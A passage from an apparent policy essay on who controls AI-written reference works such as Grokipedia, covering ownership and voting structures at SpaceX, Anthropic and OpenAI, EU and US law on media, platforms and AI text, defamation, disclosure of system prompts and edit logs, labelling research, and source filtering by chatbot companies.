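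The best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Oversight Board upheld the suspension that May but said that Facebook could not invent a penalty with no time limit. Facebook then set a two-year term. It had refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including one about how its design and ranking had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

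That refusal matters here because a ruling on one post is like a ruling on one disputed sentence in an encyclopedia entry, whereas ranking affects every post, as a system prompt affects every answer. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", but it could not reverse them.

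### Who controls SpaceX

Grokipedia's parent company, SpaceX, has public shareholders but no comparable body. It sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk mostly holds Class B shares, which carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later confirmed that they had.

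The number of votes a shareholder has is

votes = Class A shares + 10 × Class B shares

Excluding unexercised options, Musk holds about 0.85 billion Class A and 5.22 billion Class B shares. These give him about 53 billion of roughly 64 billion votes, although he owns about 46% of the shares. If he sold his Class A shares first and other Class B holders kept theirs, he could sell nearly three-quarters of his stake before losing his voting majority.

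Class B holders also elect 51% of the board by themselves, and only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. SpaceX intends to use exemptions that let a company with a controlling shareholder operate without a majority of independent directors. A shareholder would need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue the directors on the company's behalf.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected before the sale. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it asked SpaceX for equal votes, or at least for extra votes that expire within seven years. SpaceX's filing set no time limit on the extra votes. The investors were worried about money, and their letter did not address what Grok writes. But the same votes decide both, so if Musk wanted an entry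 changed, no shareholder or director could stop him without his consent.

In an interview with The Economist that Webull quotes, Musk said that he needs control to "focus on long term", meaning five to ten years. That doesn't explain why he should have the last word on an encyclopedia, though it's a reasonable argument when it comes to building rockets.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with control divided between a trust and its founders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, while a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. In practice, the trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but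 their shares carry no general votes.

Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust may also be weaker than its four seats suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. No public conflict between them and the trust has yet shown who would win.

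Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him, whereas a benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). However, a benefit corporation has wide leeway to decide what counts as a public benefit.

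OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. But it needed the staff and the investors' money to keep the company running. After a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

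After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, an overlap that *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes. Two bank chief executives joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Unless it does, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports.

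None of these powers is editorial. Anthropic's trust selects directors and gives advice. OpenAI's committee deals with safety, and a prompt that favoured one party or a source list that left out critical newspapers would probably not count as a safety issue. Either company's board could dismiss its chief executive over such a prompt or list, but only if the board's members learned of it.

### The case for an owner's right to set the line

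Owners have free-speech rights that limit how governments can regulate them. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, because the choice of what to print belongs to the paper. In 2024 it indicated that a social network's selection of posts can have similar protection. Courts haven't settled how far this protection extends to text that a model writes. But these rights don't stop an owner from making a private promise, as Murdoch did to the Bancrofts.

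A second argument is that somebody always sets the editorial line, and editors have biases of their own. Evans's critics on the staff may have had good reasons. The Scott Trust's instruction to carry on as before protects a liberal newspaper's outlook as well as its independence. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and Croatian Wikipedia's administrators showed that a group can take over a reference work without owning it. Sometimes only an owner can correct an institution that has drifted. Musk says he is correcting Wikipedia's account of the world, and Soon-Shiong and Bezos made similar claims about their newspapers.

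This argument is more persuasive for a publication that admits to a viewpoint, as the Washington Post's opinion pages now do, than for Grokipedia, which Musk presents as simply more accurate than Wikipedia. An owner who only wants to correct errors should be able to persuade a few independent people that the errors are real. A consent rule would slow the owner down, and it could fail if those people shared the bias the owner wanted to remove.

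### What the successful safeguards had in common

| Body | Who chooses its members | How it would learn of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Times directors, until 2022 | The company, with the existing directors' approval | An editor complains, or the owner asks for consent |
| Wall Street Journal committee | Buyer and seller agreed on the first five | Access to records and staff |
| Reuters trustees | The trustees | The company must ask before a sale |
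| Scott Trust | Its own board | It owns the company |
| Oversight Board | At first, Meta and the co-chairs it had picked | Users' appeals and Meta's answers |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether the owner needed someone else's approval before acting. Murdoch had to reverse the transfer of the titles, and Meta must restore a post when the board orders it, but Murdoch could remove two editors because a resignation needed nobody's approval. Independent appointment and access to information do not explain the results well. Reuters' trustees choose their own colleagues and still waived their most important rule, and the Journal's committee could inspect anything but heard about Brauchli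 too late. The cases are few and very different, so the need for approval may not explain what happens elsewhere.

A safeguard also works only if someone is willing to accept the consequences of using it. Evans would have had to stay in an unbearable job, and OpenAI's directors would have had to run a company whose staff were threatening to leave.

In one respect, a system prompt would be easier to protect than an editor. It has an exact wording and takes effect at a known moment, so a company could give an outside body a veto over each change. An owner can get around an editor's protections by persuading the editor to resign, but couldn't get around this veto that way. Retraining the model would need a separate rule, because its effects are spread over millions of answers and can't be seen in any single line of text. At SpaceX, Musk would have to agree to either arrangement, and he could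 also cancel it unless it were promised to someone outside the company who could enforce it.

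## What should be disclosed, and what can downstream AI companies do?

An owner can usually cancel a safeguard he created, so lasting restraints tend to come from the law or from other companies. European law makes many companies disclose their owners, the risks of their services and their use of AI to write text, but it does not generally make them publish the instructions they give a model. American law leaves more to contracts, lawsuits and voluntary disclosure. Downstream companies can also label an encyclopedia's text, limit its use or leave it out.

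### Is an AI encyclopedia a media service?

The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) deals most directly with owners. Since August 2025, it has required media companies to tell their audience who ultimately owns them and which shareholders can influence their strategy. Companies that provide news must also take steps to let editors decide freely "within the established editorial line" and to disclose conflicts of interest.

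The editorial duty is weaker than it sounds, because each company takes the measures it considers appropriate and an owner can still set the editorial line that the editors are free to follow. Grokipedia's readers would also learn little from being told who owns it, since Musk announced the site himself. Disclosure would be more useful for an encyclopedia with an unknown backer.

Grokipedia probably falls outside these rules anyway. The act covers businesses whose main purpose, or that of a separable section, is to provide "programmes or press publications" under their own editorial responsibility. SpaceXAI clearly meets the act's test of editorial responsibility, because it controls what Grokipedia publishes and how it is organised. But programmes consist of moving images or sound, so Grokipedia would have to be a press publication. The act takes that term from the EU's 2019 copyright directive,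 which requires a regularly updated collection mainly of journalistic writing. An entry about Monday as a day of the week isn't journalism, though one on last week's election might be. A section devoted to current events would therefore have a better claim to be a media service than the whole site.

Under another provision of the act, a very large platform must normally give a media company its reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending or hiding the company's content for breaking the platform's terms. To qualify for this protection, the media company must declare that it doesn't provide AI-generated content "without subjecting it to human review or editorial control". Grok reviews its own entries, so the company behind Grokipedia could make that declaration only if its control over Grok counted as editorial control.

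The act also requires governments to assess how large media mergers affect editorial independence and the range of opinion, separately from their effect on competition. The assessment must consider the parties' other businesses, including those outside the media. Deals involving a platform that carries news, such as X, can qualify. However, the act only counts a deal as a merger if control changes, and Musk already controlled both xAI and SpaceX when they combined. The rule might have applied to Murdoch's purchase of The Times, but it would not have applied to Grokipedia's launch, because starting a new encyclopedia isn't a merger.

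### Which AI services must assess their risks?

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to elections, fundamental rights and media pluralism, among other things, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under the EU's audit rules, the auditor needs a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that no misstatement has gone undetected.

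Wikipedia, which is run by volunteers, has had these duties, including risk assessment, since 2023. They do not apply to Grokipedia, which a single owner controls, because it has far too few visitors to reach the threshold. The threshold depends on the size of the audience, not on who controls the text.

ChatGPT is now subject to these duties too. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

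*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, because this affects media pluralism. Approved researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI. They could ask for a random sample of citations, which might settle whether ChatGPT cites Grokipedia in 1.9% of its answers or far fewer.

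The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, though this is unsettled. If it doesn't count, the assessment could miss claims that the model learned in training and repeats without a citation.

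A similar uncertainty affects Grok. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of sexualised images of real people (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X or a related system. If a company can leave its chatbot out of the assessment, even a careful auditor will be checking an incomplete document.

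That investigation was still open in early December. It concerns images that are often plainly illegal, and Vergnolle doubts that the act can deal with more contested harms, such as disinformation, if it fails to deal with these images. A slanted but lawful encyclopedia entry would be even harder to address under the act.

Enforcement is slow even when the Commission finds a breach. In late 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers effective access to public data, according to eucrim. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). But X is asking a European court to annul the 2025 decision, and in September the US Justice Department took X's side (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

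### Europe's labels for machine-written text

The EU's AI Act adds rules about AI-generated text. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although amendments in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest has a duty to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This would change little at Grokipedia, which already says that Grok checks its entries. Readers would still not learn what instructions Grok had received.

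Developers must also mark generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. If such a mark survived copying, a chatbot company could recognise AI-written text on a blog and avoid counting it as independent confirmation. But rewording tends to weaken these marks, and a mark wouldn't necessarily identify Grokipedia as the source.

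Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. In its template, the Commission asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected, ranked by how much text each supplied. Grokipedia has six million long entries, so it should appear on the list of any company that collected the whole site. The list could show whether a competitor had trained on Grokipedia, though not whether the text had changed the model's answers. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on sale then. The Commission gained stronger enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna.

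### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, among other things. The order applies only to what the government buys, so it doesn't cover Grokipedia or the public version of Grok.

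That limit matters because a company can sell the government a different version from the one it offers the public. In mid-2025, the business version of Grok was already more neutral than the public one, so an agency could buy a neutral Grok while the public used a slanted one.

Critics object that the order gives the government the influence over AI that it denies to developers. Somebody has to decide which judgments are ideological, and the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology without giving a conservative example. Officials could treat disagreement with the administration as bias. In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, a government has more power over publishers when it can easily reward them, and a large contract is an easy way to reward an AI developer. A developer that wanted to train only one model might give the public the same version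 that pleased the government.

The order's defenders can reply that every buyer specifies what it wants, and that a company may keep its judgments if it discloses them. This defence is reasonable for software that agencies use internally, but less convincing if the contract also changes what the public reads.

### Lawsuits over false statements

People can sue over false statements about them, but AI companies have some good defences. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had been warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and didn't believe the accusation. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI was at fault.

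A false encyclopedia entry may be easier to sue over. Anyone can read it, it can stay online for months, and Grokipedia labels entries as fact-checked instead of warning about errors. American public figures must still prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A company rarely knows about one false sentence among millions, but it could learn about it from a correction request. The date of that request in the edit log might then be useful evidence, particularly if the company had stopped reviewing suggestions.

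American law generally protects websites from liability for what other people write. That protection looks weak for entries that the company's own model generated, though courts have not settled the question. The protection might be stronger for passages that Grok copied from Wikipedia.

German courts may be stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact, treating the claim as xAI's own.

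European data protection law also lets people demand that a company correct inaccurate information about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, filed a complaint in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. If a European had sent xAI a formal request when Grokipedia's five-month halt began and heard nothing until it ended, the reply would have been about four months late. But exemptions for journalism and free expression could apply.

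None of these claims covers most owner influence. An entry that flatters Tesla or leaves out a scandal doesn't defame anyone, and a true but one-sided biography may contain no inaccurate data.

### What voluntary disclosure would have revealed

Companies could disclose more than the law requires. Each of these measures would have helped in a known case, but each has a gap.

| Disclosure | Case in which it would have helped | What it would miss |
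|---|---|---|
| Every system prompt, with its earlier versions | The line about offending people that xAI left out of its published prompts in July 2025 | Slant from training |
| An edit log that nobody can rewrite | Accepted edits that later appeared as rejected | Changes made outside the log |
| A list of excluded sources | Grokipedia's apparent ban on citing Wikipedia | Rules that exclude claims instead of sites |
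| A notice of the owner's interests | The flattering entry on Musk at launch | Subjects on which the owner has opinions but no business |
| An ownership label beside chatbot citations | ChatGPT's false claims about the historian Richard Evans | Claims learned in training |

xAI's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its revision history, show what publication can achieve. Willison (2025) used them to follow the company's repairs to Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, found jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked". Outsiders could therefore see both the first repair and the revision.

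They could not confirm that the published prompt was the one Grok was using. An outside auditor could check this by comparing the hashes of the two prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one letter of the text would change the code. The auditor would need access to the running system, because otherwise a company could publish one prompt and use another.

Hashes could also protect an edit log. Each new record would include the code of the previous one:

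code of record *n* = H(record *n*, code of record *n* − 1)

H is the program that calculates the code. If somebody later changed "accepted" to "rejected", the codes for that record and every later one would no longer match readers' saved copies. After the March 2026 rewrite, Grokipedia's software would have had to record separately that it could no longer find the passage, and leave the original decision unchanged. This method shows whether someone has altered a record, but not whether the record was complete or true to begin with.

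A list of excluded sources needs to include rules as well as websites. The February 2025 instruction about sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation didn't name any websites, so a list of banned sites wouldn't have revealed it.

Disclosure also has risks. People could use published safety instructions to get around them, so a company has good reason to keep some of them private. But if the company alone decides which instructions concern safety, it could hide a political instruction by calling it a safety instruction.

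### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels can make people more sceptical without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested this on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated reduced belief in true and false ones alike, though by only a third as much as labelling them false.

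Researchers can measure this ability as

discernment = belief in true claims − belief in false claims

Suppose a label lowers belief in Grokipedia's true claims from 70% to 60% and in its false ones from 50% to 40%. The gap stays at 20 points, so readers are more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A label that led them to check another source would be more useful.

Ratings of a site's reliability also seem to have modest effects. Aslett and colleagues, in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), gave people a browser extension that displayed such ratings. The extension didn't improve the average person's news diet or reduce false beliefs, but people who had read the most unreliable news did move towards better sources.

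Disclosing the owner's interests could backfire. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about their incentive, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. An encyclopedia's owner might likewise feel freer to slant an entry that carried a disclosure.

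DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made a chatbot less persuasive, but it was a prominent message about a political opponent. A small ownership label beside a link would probably have a smaller effect. No published experiment appears to have tested such labels beside chatbot citations.

### What other companies and Wikipedia can do

Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia because of circular sourcing, doubts about whether readers could verify its claims, and copyright concerns. They make such decisions in public discussions and can reverse them later. The decision protects Wikipedia from direct citations of Grokipedia, but it doesn't bind chatbot companies.

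Those companies could restrict their use of Grokipedia without banning it. For example, they could let their chatbots use it for dates and definitions but require a second, independent source for claims about living people. That rule might have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claims about Evans.

Requiring independent support would also discard a lot of good information. Suppose a chatbot finds 1,000 claims in Grokipedia, 20 of which are false, and independent sources support 5% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. The rule would let through one false claim and 392 true ones. The error rate would fall from 2% to about 0.25%, but the chatbot would lose 588 true claims, many of them on the obscure subjects where Grokipedia is most useful. Applying the rule only to claims about living people would reduce this loss.

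Developers who leave Grokipedia out of their training data also avoid the question of whether its licence allows them to train on it. For most entries that don't come from Wikipedia, the licence allows non-commercial and research use, as well as commercial use if the user follows xAI's rules.

*TildeOpen LLM* shows how hard it is to filter by anything other than web address. After removing banned propaganda sites, its developers still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics by which words tended to appear together, and deleted topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final Russian collection contains 77.5 billion tokens, so the deleted documents would have added about 4 billion if they were of average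 length.

Filtering by topic catches copies that a list of websites misses, but it cannot distinguish propaganda from criticism of it, so it would also remove exiled Russian journalists' reports on the war and gay Russians' accounts of their own lives. The developers tested the finished model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, which don't show whether the filter made the model's political answers fairer.

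### Does filtering only move the power elsewhere?

A company that filters out Grokipedia replaces Musk's editorial decision with its own. OpenAI and Google compete with xAI, so they have a commercial reason to exclude its encyclopedia. If the major AI companies all used the same outside list of unreliable sites, one mistake in it could remove a fair source from all their chatbots.

Filtering is an exercise of power, as the objection says, but chatbot companies can't avoid it. A chatbot that reads ten pages out of thousands leaves out the rest, and Google's ranking of Grokipedia affected Grokipedia's reach without any announced ban. Companies can still choose whether to publish their criteria, apply them to their own products and let publishers appeal. TildeOpen's developers at least described what they removed, so others can criticise the choice.

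Criteria about how a site operates are less open to political abuse than criteria about its opinions. For example, an AI company could stop treating any encyclopedia as a current source if the encyclopedia had made no decisions on corrections for 90 days. That rule would have applied to Grokipedia from late July 2026 until it resumed reviews in September, without anyone having to judge its politics. The rule would not apply to a slanted encyclopedia that processed corrections promptly.
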